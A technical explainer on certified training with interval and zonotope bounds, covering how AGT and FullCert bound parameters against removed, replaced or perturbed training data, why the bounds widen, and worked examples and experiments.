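CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 for networks with fixed weights, bounds each output by linear functions of the input instead of constants. It first encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's value before the ReLU lies in $[l, u]$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the upper line runs from 0 at $l$ to $u$ at $u$. CROWN then works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the input is left. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients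 and the lower line for those with negative coefficients. In the example, the two terms in $x$ cancel and both bounds are exactly 1.

Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to interval weights, so the coefficients are also intervals. If the two weights on $x$ in the example both lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$, the coefficient of $x$ in the output is $[-0.2, 0.2]$ and the output lies in $[0.8, 1.2]$. This is the exact range, whereas IBP gives $[-0.1, 2.1]$.

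A coefficient such as $[-0.1, 0.3]$ could be negative or positive, so its sign no longer determines which of the two lines to use. In that case, the extended method uses constant bounds for that neuron.

Linear bounds can be worse than constant bounds when the weights are intervals, although for fixed weights one would expect them to be at least as good. The difference comes from the order of multiplication. IBP multiplies from the input forwards, and CROWN multiplies from the output backwards. Take an exact input $(1, 1)$, a first layer with exact weights $(1, -1)$ and a second layer with a weight in $[1, 2]$, and ignore the ReLU. IBP computes $1 - 1 = 0$ for the first layer, so the output is exactly 0. CROWN first multiplies the two layers to get $([1, 2], [-2, -1])$, in which the uncertain weight occurs twice, once for each input. Applying this product to the input gives $[-1, 1]$.

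When Sosnin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks that predict household electricity use, CROWN gave narrower parameter bounds for deeper networks, while IBP's could be narrower for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they computed both and kept the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound for each value. The result is sound because both intervals contain every possible value, so their overlap does too.

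CROWN could in principle cover the backward pass too, but linear bounds on the derivative of the loss tend to be loose. For softmax, they can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues got the narrowest bounds by using CROWN or IBP for the forward pass and IBP for the backward pass.

### Averaging over the batch

Each example $i$ in a batch of $b$ now has a lower bound $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and an upper bound $\delta_U^{(i)}$ on its gradient. FullCert allows every example to change, so it can use the plain interval average. If at most $n$ examples can change, that average is still sound but much too wide. Sosnin and colleagues therefore give a separate rule for each perturbation model.

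We can compare the rules with three data points $(x, y)$: $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$. The model is $wx$ with squared error. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and the batch contains all three points. The gradient for one point is $2x(wx - y)$, so the three gradients at the start are $-2$, $-8$ and $-4$. Ordinary training averages them to $-4.667$ and moves $w$ to 0.467.

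**Removal.** The average is largest when the $n$ smallest gradients are gone, and smallest when the $n$ largest are gone:

$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b-n} \big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } \delta_U^{(i)}\big), \qquad \Delta_L = \frac{1}{b-n} \big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ smallest } \delta_L^{(i)}\big)$$

With $n = 1$, the largest average is $(-2 - 4)/2 = -3$ and the smallest is $(-8 - 4)/2 = -6$. After the step, $w$ lies in $[0.3, 0.6]$. Both ends are reachable, since removing the second point gives $0.3$ and removing the first gives $0.6$. The rule also covers removing fewer than $n$ points, because dropping another of the smallest terms never lowers an average.

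"Largest" here must refer to signed value, so $-2$ is larger than $-8$. The paper describes the terms as sorted "by magnitude", but its proof uses the signed order. Sorting by absolute value would give wrong bounds.

The rule picks the worst points separately for each of the network's parameters. Suppose a batch has two examples, with gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ for two parameters, and one may be removed. The average can be $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or, with no removal, $(1, 1)$. The rule gives an upper bound of 2 for each parameter, so the box also contains $(2, 2)$, which would require removing a different example for each parameter. Sosnin and colleagues accept this looseness in all three rules because a box can't record which points produced its bounds.

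**Replacement.** No finite bounds can allow for every new point. At $w = 0$, for example, a point with $x = 1$ and $y = 1{,}000{,}000$ has a gradient of $-2{,}000{,}000$. AGT therefore clips every entry of every example's gradient to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$ before averaging. The rule then removes the $n$ most helpful terms and adds the worst that clipping permits:

$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b} \big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } \delta_U^{(i)} + n\kappa\big), \qquad \Delta_L = \frac{1}{b} \big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ smallest } \delta_L^{(i)} - n\kappa\big)$$

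Here $\delta_L$ and $\delta_U$ are bounds on the gradients after each entry is clipped separately. Private training methods usually shrink the whole gradient vector when it is too long, but clipping each entry suits intervals better because only the two ends of each interval need to be clipped.

The nominal model has to train with the same clipping, or the guarantee won't apply to it. With $\kappa = 3$, the three gradients become $-2$, $-3$ and $-3$. For $n = 1$, the bounds on the average are

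$$\Delta_U = \frac{-2 - 3 + 3}{3} = -0.667, \qquad \Delta_L = \frac{-3 - 3 - 3}{3} = -3$$

and $w$ lies in $[0.067, 0.3]$. Training with clipping on the recorded data gives 0.267, which is inside. Training without clipping gives 0.467, which is outside, even though nobody has replaced any data.

A small $\kappa$ limits the effect of each new point, but it also changes what the model learns from the genuine ones. Sosnin and colleagues used values from 0.02 to 0.9 in their experiments on private prediction and on a toy dataset.

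**Bounded change.** If up to $n$ points can change by a limited amount, each example needs two gradient intervals. The first, $[\delta_L, \delta_U]$, uses the recorded example. The second, $[\tilde\delta_L, \tilde\delta_U]$, also allows for every permitted change to its features and label. The upper bound on the average takes the recorded examples as a basis and adds the $n$ largest increases:

$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b} \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} \delta_U^{(i)} + \text{sum of the } n \text{ largest } \big(\tilde\delta_U^{(i)} - \delta_U^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

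The lower bound adds the $n$ smallest (most negative) values of $\tilde\delta_L^{(i)} - \delta_L^{(i)}$ to the sum of the $\delta_L^{(i)}$. When $n = b$, this becomes the plain interval average that FullCert uses.

To prove the bounds, we fix one parameter and any batch that the perturbation model permits, and let $I$ be the set of changed examples. Each unchanged example has a gradient of at most $\delta_U^{(i)}$, and each changed one has a gradient of at most $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}$, an increase of $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)} - \delta_U^{(i)}$ in the bound. The sum of the gradients is therefore at most the sum of all the $\delta_U^{(i)}$ plus the increases for the examples in $I$. No increase is negative, because leaving an example unchanged is permitted. Since $I$ has at most $n$ members, its increases add up to at most the sum of the $n$ largest. Dividing by $b$ gives $\Delta_U$, and the same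 argument with the signs reversed gives $\Delta_L$.

### The update and the full algorithm

The update is an interval subtraction, which takes opposite ends:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L$$

The width of each interval therefore grows, or at best stays the same, with every step.

The complete algorithm can run ordinary training and interval training side by side, as in the 2024 version of AGT:

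```
input:  model, dataset, fixed batches B_1 ... B_T,
        starting parameters θ0, learning rate α,
        perturbation model (with its n, ε, ν or κ)

θ ← θ0                              # nominal parameters
lo ← θ0;  hi ← θ0                   # parameter bounds

for t = 1 to T:

    # ordinary step on the recorded data
    g ← average gradient over B_t at θ
        (for replacement: clip each example's gradient first)
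    θ ← θ - α * g

    # interval step
    for each example (x, y) in B_t:
        bound the forward pass for x and [lo, hi]
        bound the loss derivative for y
        bound the backward pass to get [dL, dU]
        (for bounded change: repeat with the intervals
         for x and y to get the second pair of bounds)
        (for replacement: clip dL and dU)

    [gL, gU] ← averaging rule for the perturbation model
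    (lo, hi) ← (lo - α * gU, hi - α * gL)

return θ, [lo, hi]
```

The nominal parameters $\theta$ are those of the model that the user will deploy. The recorded dataset is one of the possible datasets, so $\theta$ must always lie between `lo` and `hi`, apart from small differences due to rounding. Checking this at every step takes little computation and can catch programming errors.

Soundness follows by induction over the steps. At the start, both bounds equal the exact starting parameters, which are the same for every possible dataset. Suppose the bounds are valid before step $t$. Then for any possible dataset, the parameters lie in $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$, so the averaging rule guarantees that the average gradient lies in $[\Delta_L, \Delta_U]$. Subtracting the gradient's upper bound from the parameter's lower bound gives at most the true new value, and subtracting the gradient's lower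 bound from the parameter's upper bound gives at least that value. The bounds are therefore valid after step $t$.

The proof assumes a fixed order of examples, because the bounds at each step depend on which examples are in the batch. Sosnin and colleagues mention that this assumption can be dropped by taking the largest and smallest terms over the whole dataset instead of the batch. The resulting bounds are sound for every order but wider, since they allow for the worst possible batch at every step.

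The framework also applies to momentum and to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, but Sosnin and colleagues work out the details only for plain gradient descent. With momentum, the algorithm would need a second interval for the running average of past gradients. Adam also divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and interval division is undefined when the divisor could be zero.

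### Two steps by hand

In this example, at most one of the three earlier points has a wrong label, off by up to 0.5, and the inputs are exact. The label error changes that point's gradient, $2x(wx - y)$, by up to $2x \times 0.5 = x$, which is 1 for the first and third points and 2 for the second. The table lists the gradient intervals for both steps.

| Step | Point | Gradient with recorded label | Gradient if the label may be wrong | Extra at each end |
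|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −2 | [−3, −1] | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | −8 | [−10, −6] | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −4 | [−5, −3] | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | [−1.200, −0.933] | [−2.200, 0.067] | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | [−4.800, −3.733] | [−6.800, −1.733] | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | [−3.200, −2.933] | [−4.200, −1.933] | 1 |

In the first step, $w$ is exactly 0 and the gradients with the recorded labels add up to $-14$. Only one label can be wrong, so the rule adds only the largest extra, which is 2:

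$$\Delta_L = \frac{-14 - 2}{3} = -5.333, \qquad \Delta_U = \frac{-14 + 2}{3} = -4$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new interval for $w$ is $[0.400, 0.533]$. Both ends can be reached by setting the second point's label to 1.5 or 2.5. The plain average over three uncertain labels would have summed the extras to $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ and given $[0.333, 0.600]$, which is twice as wide.

In the second step, $w$ is an interval, so even the gradients with the recorded labels are uncertain. For the second point, for example, $wx$ lies in $[0.800, 1.067]$. Subtracting the label 2 gives $[-1.200, -0.933]$, and multiplying by $2x = 4$ gives $[-4.800, -3.733]$. The lower ends for the three points add up to $-9.2$ and the upper ends to $-7.6$. With the largest extra again equal to 2, the bounds on the average are

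$$\Delta_L = \frac{-9.2 - 2}{3} = -3.733, \qquad \Delta_U = \frac{-7.6 + 2}{3} = -1.867$$

and the update gives

$$w_L = 0.400 + 0.187 = 0.587, \qquad w_U = 0.533 + 0.373 = 0.907$$

This example is simple enough to compute the exact reachable range for comparison. Let $s$ be the total effect of the label error on the sum of the gradients, with the sign chosen so that a higher label gives a positive $s$. It lies between $-2$ and 2, and has the same value in both steps because the dataset doesn't change during training. The sum of the gradients is $12w - 14 - s$, so one step is

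$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{0.1}{3}(12w - 14 - s) = 0.6\,w + \frac{14 + s}{30}$$

With a starting value of 0, this gives $(14 + s)/30$ after one step and $1.6 \times (14 + s)/30$ after two. The exact range after two steps is therefore $[0.640, 0.853]$, and the recorded labels give 0.747. The computed interval, $[0.587, 0.907]$, is 1.5 times as wide as the exact range.

As in the earlier one-parameter example, all of the extra width arises because the parameter appears twice in the update. The new value depends on $0.6w$, but interval arithmetic computes $w - 0.4w$, so the width of $w$ is multiplied by 1.4 instead of 0.6.

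The algorithm also allows a different label to be wrong in each step. This makes no difference here, since an error in the second point's label has the largest effect in both steps, and always in the same direction.

### Software

Standard deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch can't run this algorithm without changes, because they require each parameter and gradient to be a single number. Lorenz and colleagues wrote an open-source library for it, BoundFlow, which uses PyTorch's basic vector operations and so can run on graphics processors. PyTorch's layers and its automatic differentiation, which derives the backward pass from the forward pass, don't accept intervals, so BoundFlow has its own layers, models and gradient computations. It covers the basic layers with interval bounds, and users can add other operations or kinds of bounds. A new layer needs sound forward and backward rules.

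AGT's Python code is also open source and accompanies the paper that Sosnin and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The choice between the two depends mainly on the perturbation model, since a limit on the number of wrong, missing or replaced examples requires AGT's averaging rules.

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over the batch, so a library can add them up as it goes. Under these rules, AGT has to compare the examples with each other for every parameter, so it needs separate gradient bounds for each example. The comparisons for different parameters are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. Sosnin and colleagues report that interval training typically takes less than twice as long again as ordinary training.

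## Why the bounds widen during training, and how to limit it

In the three-point example, the computed interval for the weight is exact after one step, 1.5 times too wide after two, and 28 times too wide after ten. The excess grows exponentially, so interval bounds work best for short training runs.

### The dependency problem

If $w$ lies in $[1, 2]$, then $w - w$ is zero, but interval subtraction gives $[1, 2] - [1, 2] = [-1, 1]$ because it treats the two occurrences of $w$ as separate unknowns. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem.

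A gradient step $\theta - \alpha g(\theta)$ has the same structure, since the gradient $g$ depends on $\theta$. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so, as Lorenz and colleagues point out, the radius $r$ of a parameter's interval changes in each step to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \alpha\, r_g$$

where $r_g$ is the radius of the gradient's interval. In real training, by contrast, the two terms of the step partly cancel. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a run with a larger weight also has a larger gradient, so its weight falls by more, and with a suitable learning rate two runs on the same data draw together.

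In the three-point example, an exact step multiplies the old radius by 0.6 and an interval step multiplies it by 1.4. In both cases the uncertain label adds about 0.067 per step:

$$\text{exact: } r_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,r + 0.067 \qquad\qquad \text{interval: } r_{\text{new}} = 1.4\,r + 0.067$$

| Steps | Exact radius | Interval radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.160 | 1.5 |
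| 3 | 0.131 | 0.291 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.166 | 4.65 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 139 | 836 |

The exact radius never exceeds $0.067/0.4 = 0.167$, however long training lasts, but the interval radius grows without limit. After ten steps, every possible model has a weight between 0.99 and 1.33, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of $-3.49$ and 5.81.

More precise labels help only a little. If the label could be off by at most 0.05 instead of 0.5, both radii would be ten times smaller at every step, but the interval radius would still reach 4.65, after about 17 steps instead of ten.

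### Why larger models have wider bounds

With several parameters, the gradient for each one depends on all the others, and interval arithmetic adds up their radii. Take a linear model with $d$ inputs, each either 1 or $-1$, and squared error. If all the weights have the same radius, one step multiplies it by $1 + 2\alpha d$. With a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is 1.02 for one input and 1.2 for ten. Over 50 steps, the radius grows about 2.7-fold with one input and 9,100-fold with ten. Real training is stable at this learning rate in both cases.

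A network with several layers also multiplies uncertain weights by each other. Suppose that the model is $f(x) = vwx$, with one example whose input and label are both 1, and that both weights lie within $r$ of 1, with $r$ below 1. The gradient for $v$ is $2(vw - 1)w$. Its interval has radius $4r + 4r^2$, so one step multiplies the radius by

$$1 + 4\alpha(1 + r)$$

The factor now grows with $r$, so wide bounds widen faster than narrow ones. A deep network's bounds can go from usable to useless within a few training steps. Sosnin and colleagues note that bounds on a network's output tend to weaken exponentially with depth even within a single pass.

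Most of the width can be an artefact of the method. When Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten parameters for 14 steps, allowing for one flipped label, the interval widths totalled 339.7. A far slower method that tracks dependencies through the whole run gave 15.3. Zonotopes also reduce the excess by recording which values share a source of error.

### When interval training stops making progress

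Lorenz and colleagues analyse when training with bounds can still approach an optimum, and they distinguish two causes of failure. The first is that ordinary gradient descent diverges on at least one possible dataset. If the bounds were exact, this would be the only cause, so convergence of the bounds would prove that no permitted change to the data could have made training diverge.

The second cause is over-approximation, for which they sketch a proof based on a 1998 analysis by Léon Bottou. They assume that:

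- the loss is convex, with a single optimum and a non-zero gradient everywhere else,
- every step uses the full dataset,
- the gradients are bounded,
- the learning rate falls over time but never reaches zero.

For an ordinary run with optimum $\theta^*$, let $h_t = (\theta_t - \theta^*)^2$ be the squared distance from the optimum after step $t$. Mathematicians call such a sequence of non-negative numbers a Lyapunov sequence, and use it to prove convergence by showing that it converges. Inserting the gradient step gives

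$$h_{t+1} - h_t = -2\alpha_t(\theta_t - \theta^*)\,\nabla J(\theta_t) + \alpha_t^2\big(\nabla J(\theta_t)\big)^2$$

where $J$ is the loss. The second term stays under control because the gradients are bounded and the learning rate falls. The first term is negative, because on a convex loss the gradient points away from the optimum, so $\theta_t - \theta^*$ and the gradient have the same sign. The distance therefore tends to shrink.

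In the interval version, $\theta_t$ becomes an interval $\Theta_t$, and the optimum becomes an interval $\Theta^*$ because each possible dataset has its own optimum. The argument holds only if every value in the product of $\Theta_t - \Theta^*$ and the gradient interval is positive. If $\Theta_t$ and $\Theta^*$ overlap, their difference contains zero, so the product does too. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the algorithm starts to diverge as soon as the parameter interval contains the optimum.

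The three-point example behaves in this way. If $s$ is again the effect of the label error on the sum of the gradients, between $-2$ and 2, the optimum is $(14 + s)/12$, so $\Theta^* = [1, 1.333]$. The bounds after each of the first five steps are:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.907 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 1.205 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 1.489 |
| 5 | 0.346 | 1.806 |

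Up to step 3, both bounds move towards the optimum, although the interval is already widening. At step 3, the upper bound passes 1, the smallest possible optimum. From then on, the weight may be too large for some possible datasets, so the bounds have to allow for the next update decreasing it, and the lower bound starts to fall.

This analysis does not carry over to neural networks. Their losses are non-convex, with saddle points and many optima. For example, swapping two hidden neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions. Training also usually uses mini-batches. Even for a convex loss, the condition is incomplete when there are several parameters. Two boxes are disjoint if their intervals for just one parameter are disjoint, but the other parameters can still make the total product negative.

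Bounds that diverge are still correct, and they can still be useful for some steps. In the three-point model, for example, they prove that the weight is positive up to step 6, which is enough for a user who only needs to know that. The analysis therefore explains one way that training with bounds fails, but a user can't work out from it how many steps a particular network can be trained before the bounds become useless.

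Lorenz and colleagues conclude that fewer training steps give more precise bounds, partly because there is less over-approximation and partly because an attacker has less influence on a short run. They also find that small steps help, because the parameters approach the optimum slowly and the interval does not include the optimum too early.

### Tests on Two-Moons

Lorenz and colleagues tested how several settings affect certified accuracy, the share of test points that every model within the bounds classifies correctly. They trained small fully connected networks from random starting values on Two-Moons, with 1,000 training points and 200 test points, and let every feature of every training point be off by up to $\epsilon$. The last three rows of the table are for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

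| Setting | Values tested | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 83.9, 82.2, 71.5, 36.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5, 10 | 71, 71, 75, 74, 72 |
| Batch size | 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 72.5, 72.5, 70.5, 70.5 |
| Hidden neurons per layer | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 71.5, 72.5, 79.0, 63.0 |

The radius has by far the largest effect. Its figures are averages over ten runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation rises from 3.6 percentage points at the smallest radius to 14.8 at the largest. At large radii, some starting values lead to bounds that do not converge. The average of 36.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes because a test point without a guarantee counts as a failure.

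The other rows are weaker evidence. Lorenz and colleagues give no spread for them, and all the values are multiples of half a percentage point, as single runs on 200 test points would produce. At the same radius of 0.01, the standard deviation between seeds was 11.2 percentage points. Results differ by at most 4 percentage points (eight test points) between learning rates and 2 percentage points between batch sizes, so chance could easily explain both differences.

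Lorenz and colleagues interpret the last row as a trade-off. A larger network fits the data better, but beyond some size the extra over-approximation outweighs the gain. That is plausible, but the drop from 79% to 63% is only about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds.

### Small steps or few steps?

The best learning rate in these tests was 1.0, a hundred times the default of 0.01, although the theory recommends small steps. Lorenz and colleagues say this is because a high learning rate reaches the optimum in fewer steps, so less over-approximation accumulates. That explanation requires the runs with a high learning rate to have stopped earlier. They could have, because 100 passes through the data was only a maximum, but the paper doesn't report how many steps each run took.

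The three-point example supports the explanation. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step multiplies the interval radius by $1 + 4\alpha$ and the distance from the optimum by $1 - 4\alpha$. The next table shows the result of training until the weight for the recorded labels is at least 99% of the way to its optimum.

| Learning rate | Steps needed | Interval radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
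| 0.01 | 113 | 13.8 | 0.165 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.65 | 0.166 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.165 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The interval radius falls as the step size grows, and a single step at step size 0.25 gives the exact range. With a fixed number of steps, smaller steps give a smaller radius, because the model has trained less. Ten steps at step size 0.01 give a radius of 0.08, but move the weight only a third of the distance.

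So the recommendation to take small steps applies when the number of steps is fixed. Fewer, larger steps are better for making a fixed amount of progress. But in this example, step sizes above 0.25 overshoot the optimum, and those above 0.5 make ordinary training diverge. A real network also has no single learning rate that takes all its parameters to an optimum in one step.

### Tests on household electricity data

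Sosnin and colleagues ran similar tests with AGT on a much larger dataset of about two million records of household electricity use. The standard model had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and trained for 205 steps, one pass through the data in batches of 10,000. The learning rate started at 0.02 and decayed during training. After each step, they computed the best and worst mean squared error on test data that any model within the parameter bounds could have.

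Sosnin and colleagues first varied the perturbation model. Raising the number of changed points $n$, the feature radius $\epsilon$ or the label radius $\nu$ widened the bounds on the error, as expected. They report that the bounds were still somewhat informative at $n = 10{,}000$, where every point in every batch could change.

They then fixed the perturbation model at $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ with exact labels, and varied the training settings. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, and larger batches gave tighter ones. With a higher learning rate, the model improved faster but the bounds also loosened faster. This agrees with the three-point example, because a run with a higher learning rate has moved further by a given step.

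Batch size matters here but hardly mattered in the FullCert tests, and the averaging rules explain why. If a change to one point can shift its gradient by at most $e$, then $n$ changed points in a batch of $b$ can shift the average by at most

$$\frac{n}{b}\, e$$

Sosnin and colleagues keep $n$ fixed, so doubling the batch size halves this term. In FullCert, every point can change, so $n = b$ and the term is $e$ for any batch size.

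Dilution reduces the new uncertainty added in each step, but not the factor that multiplies the old uncertainty. Suppose we copy the three example points 100 times, with still only one wrong label among the 300. After ten steps the interval radius is 0.047 instead of 4.65, but it keeps growing by a factor of about 1.4 per step and reaches 4.65 after 24 steps. Collecting more data doesn't dilute the uncertainty if the new records have the same error rate, because $n$ then has to rise in proportion.

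To see how loose the bounds were, Sosnin and colleagues also attacked the training run. At each step, the attack picked 2,000 random points from the batch and shifted their features by up to 0.02, in the direction that pushed selected parameters furthest from their normal path in training. The resulting parameters stayed close to those of the clean run, while the computed boxes extended much further. In a second attack, they tried to stop the model from learning one example by giving copies of it random labels. The loss on that example stayed well within the bounds.

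These attacks can't show how much of the gap is over-approximation, because they were simple heuristics with randomly chosen points, and a better attack might have moved the parameters further. The true reachable set extends at least as far as the attacked runs and no further than the bounds.

### Settings that keep the bounds narrow

The most effective way to limit the widening is to take fewer steps, with larger batches and a higher learning rate. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get meaningful guarantees. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits in only three steps, each on all 60,000 images, with a learning rate that started at 5.

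The bounds widen less in a smaller model because it has fewer radii to add up in each gradient and fewer layers of uncertain weights to multiply. If trusted preprocessing can reduce the number of inputs, the first layer becomes smaller too.

Pretraining a model on trusted data shortens the part of training that needs bounds. Lorenz and colleagues tested this by pretraining models to different accuracies on 100 unperturbed samples, then training them with bounds on the perturbed data. Models that started closer to their final accuracy ended with higher certified accuracy, but they gained less from the perturbed data. When pretraining had already reached the optimum, certified accuracy was about the same before and after the bounded training, so a strong guarantee obtained this way comes more from the trusted data than from the method.

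Training only the last layers limits the widening further. The frozen layers have exact weights, so if the inputs are also exact, their outputs are exact too, and the intervals begin at the first trained layer. If only the final layer is trained, the model is linear in its uncertain weights, so no uncertain weights multiply each other. With the usual losses, the training problem is also convex, which brings it much closer to the setting of the convergence analysis. Sosnin and colleagues used this approach for retinal scans and steering angles.

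Uncertainty in the features carries through the frozen layers, so for the retinal scans Sosnin and colleagues pretrained the network to be robust to small changes in its inputs.

They also report weaker guarantees for classification with many classes than for regression or binary classification, because the bounds on the multi-class cross-entropy loss are especially loose. With ten classes whose raw outputs all lie in $[-1, 1]$, the interval for each probability is $[0.01, 0.45]$. The ten upper bounds add up to 4.5, although the probabilities must sum to 1, and the backward pass combines all ten intervals. A two-class model with a single output in $[-1, 1]$ has one interval, $[0.27, 0.73]$. If the application allows it, merging classes, for example into "normal" and "abnormal", gives narrower bounds.

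Clipping limits how fast the bounds widen. If training clips every gradient entry to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$, the radius of the average gradient is at most $\kappa$, so each step adds at most $\alpha\kappa$ to a parameter's radius, and the radius grows at most linearly with the number of steps. A user can clip even under the rules that don't require it, as long as the deployed model is also trained with clipping.

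The width of the bounds also depends on the perturbation model. When Sosnin and colleagues compared four perturbation models on a toy dataset of 3,000 points, removal gave the tightest bounds and replacement the loosest. A user who expects only deletion requests doesn't need bounds that also cover arbitrary replacements.

All these settings can make the model worse, and a model trained for zero steps has bounds of zero width. Certified accuracy is therefore a better criterion than width for choosing the settings, because it requires the predictions to be correct as well as stable.

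### Signs of failure during a run

The simplest check is to plot the average width of the parameter intervals on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps. A straight line means the width is growing by a constant factor at each step, so a user can estimate how many more steps can be run before the bounds are too wide to be useful. A line that bends upwards suggests that products of uncertain weights now cause most of the widening, and the bounds will probably be useless soon.

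The interval for a parameter's average gradient gives an earlier warning. If it contains zero, the update lowers the parameter's lower bound and raises its upper bound. This happened in the fourth step of the three-point example, right after the parameter interval reached the possible optima. Some parameters will reach this state near the end of any successful run, since gradients approach zero at an optimum. If most of them reach it while the ordinary loss is still high, further steps will mainly widen the bounds.

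In a classifier, the intervals for the predicted probabilities on the training examples also show when training can no longer narrow the parameter bounds. This happens once most of those intervals run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, because the gradient bounds then allow for a model that is confidently wrong about every example.

Certified accuracy on held-out data often shows the best time to stop training. It rises while the model is learning and falls once the widening of the bounds outweighs the gains from further training, even if ordinary accuracy is still improving. The guarantee then covers only models trained for the same number of steps.

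Finally, the bounds can overflow. An infinite bound is still sound, but subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which is not a valid bound. The program should stop as soon as such a value appears, because a later check could otherwise pass by mistake.

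## Keeping track of shared errors with zonotopes

A zonotope represents every uncertain number as a formula in shared unknowns, so errors from the same source can cancel. This avoids much of the dependency problem. For linear regression with uncertain labels, it removes the excess width completely. Some excess width remains when the features are uncertain, and much more remains for neural networks.

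### Formulas with shared symbols

Suppose one thermometer gave two readings, 20 and 23 degrees, and may have a constant offset of up to 0.1. Let the noise symbol $\varepsilon_1$ be an unknown number between $-1$ and 1. The true temperatures are then $20 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$ and $23 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$, and their difference is exactly 3. Interval arithmetic gives a difference between 2.8 and 3.2.

If each reading also has its own rounding error of up to 0.05, each formula gets a symbol of its own:

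$$t_1 = 20 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 + 0.05\varepsilon_2, \qquad t_2 = 23 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 + 0.05\varepsilon_3$$

The offset still cancels in the difference, which is $3 - 0.05\varepsilon_2 + 0.05\varepsilon_3$. The difference therefore lies within 0.1 of 3, while interval arithmetic guarantees only that it lies within 0.3 of 3.

In general, a zonotope has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of coefficients:

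$$Z = \{\, c + G\varepsilon : \varepsilon \in [-1, 1]^q \,\}$$

Each row of $G$ belongs to one uncertain number, and each of the $q$ columns, called generators, gives the effect of one symbol on all the numbers. A box is the special case in which no two numbers share a symbol.

Multiplying a zonotope by an exact matrix $W$ and adding an exact vector $b$ gives the zonotope with centre $Wc + b$ and coefficients $WG$, without over-approximation. To add two numbers, we add their centres and the coefficients of matching symbols. The bounds for a single number are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of $G$.

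### The three-point example with formulas

Take the points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$ again, and now let all three labels be off by up to 0.5. The labels become $1 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$, $2 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$ and $2 + 0.5\varepsilon_3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow 0.6\,w + \frac{14 + \varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3}{30}$$

The formula keeps the exact factor of 0.6, where intervals had 1.4. Starting from 0, the first two steps give

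$$w^{(1)} = 0.467 + 0.033\varepsilon_1 + 0.067\varepsilon_2 + 0.033\varepsilon_3$$

$$w^{(2)} = 0.747 + 0.053\varepsilon_1 + 0.107\varepsilon_2 + 0.053\varepsilon_3$$

After two steps the zonotope's radius is 0.213, compared with 0.320 for intervals. After ten steps it is 0.331, compared with 9.31. The zonotope's radius is exact at every step because the update is linear in the weight and the labels, so each setting of the three symbols corresponds to one possible dataset and the weight that training on it produces.

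The formula also shows that an error in the second label moves the weight twice as far as an equal error in either of the others.

This lets us set a limit, after training, on how many labels are wrong. The recorded labels are at the centre, so a correct label has $\varepsilon_i = 0$. If at most $n$ labels are wrong, we add up only the $n$ largest coefficients. For $n = 1$ the radius after two steps is 0.107, which matches the exact range from 0.640 to 0.853 found earlier for one wrong label. Unlike AGT's per-batch limit, this limit applies to the whole dataset even with mini-batches, because each label keeps the same symbol throughout training.

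### From a table with gaps to a zonotope of datasets

Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to tables with missing or imprecise entries. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zorro*, demonstrate the resulting open-source software on a table of nine people, which a linear model uses to predict savings from age and income. Ages can run from 18 to 120 and incomes from 0 to 200,000. Two rows of the table, in thousands for the money columns, become

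$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 60 & 6 \\ ? & ? & [8, 9] \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 69 + 51\varepsilon_1 & 60 & 6 \\ 69 + 51\varepsilon_2 & 100 + 100\varepsilon_3 & 8.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The whole table has 27 entries, seven of them uncertain, so the set of possible datasets is a zonotope in 27 dimensions with seven symbols.

Entries with a common error can share a symbol. If all the incomes come from one source and may be off by the same unknown amount, one symbol covers the entire column. A zonotope still can't represent every rule, because it is always symmetric about its centre and has no gaps. So a missing yes-or-no answer becomes $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon$, which includes every value between 0 and 1.

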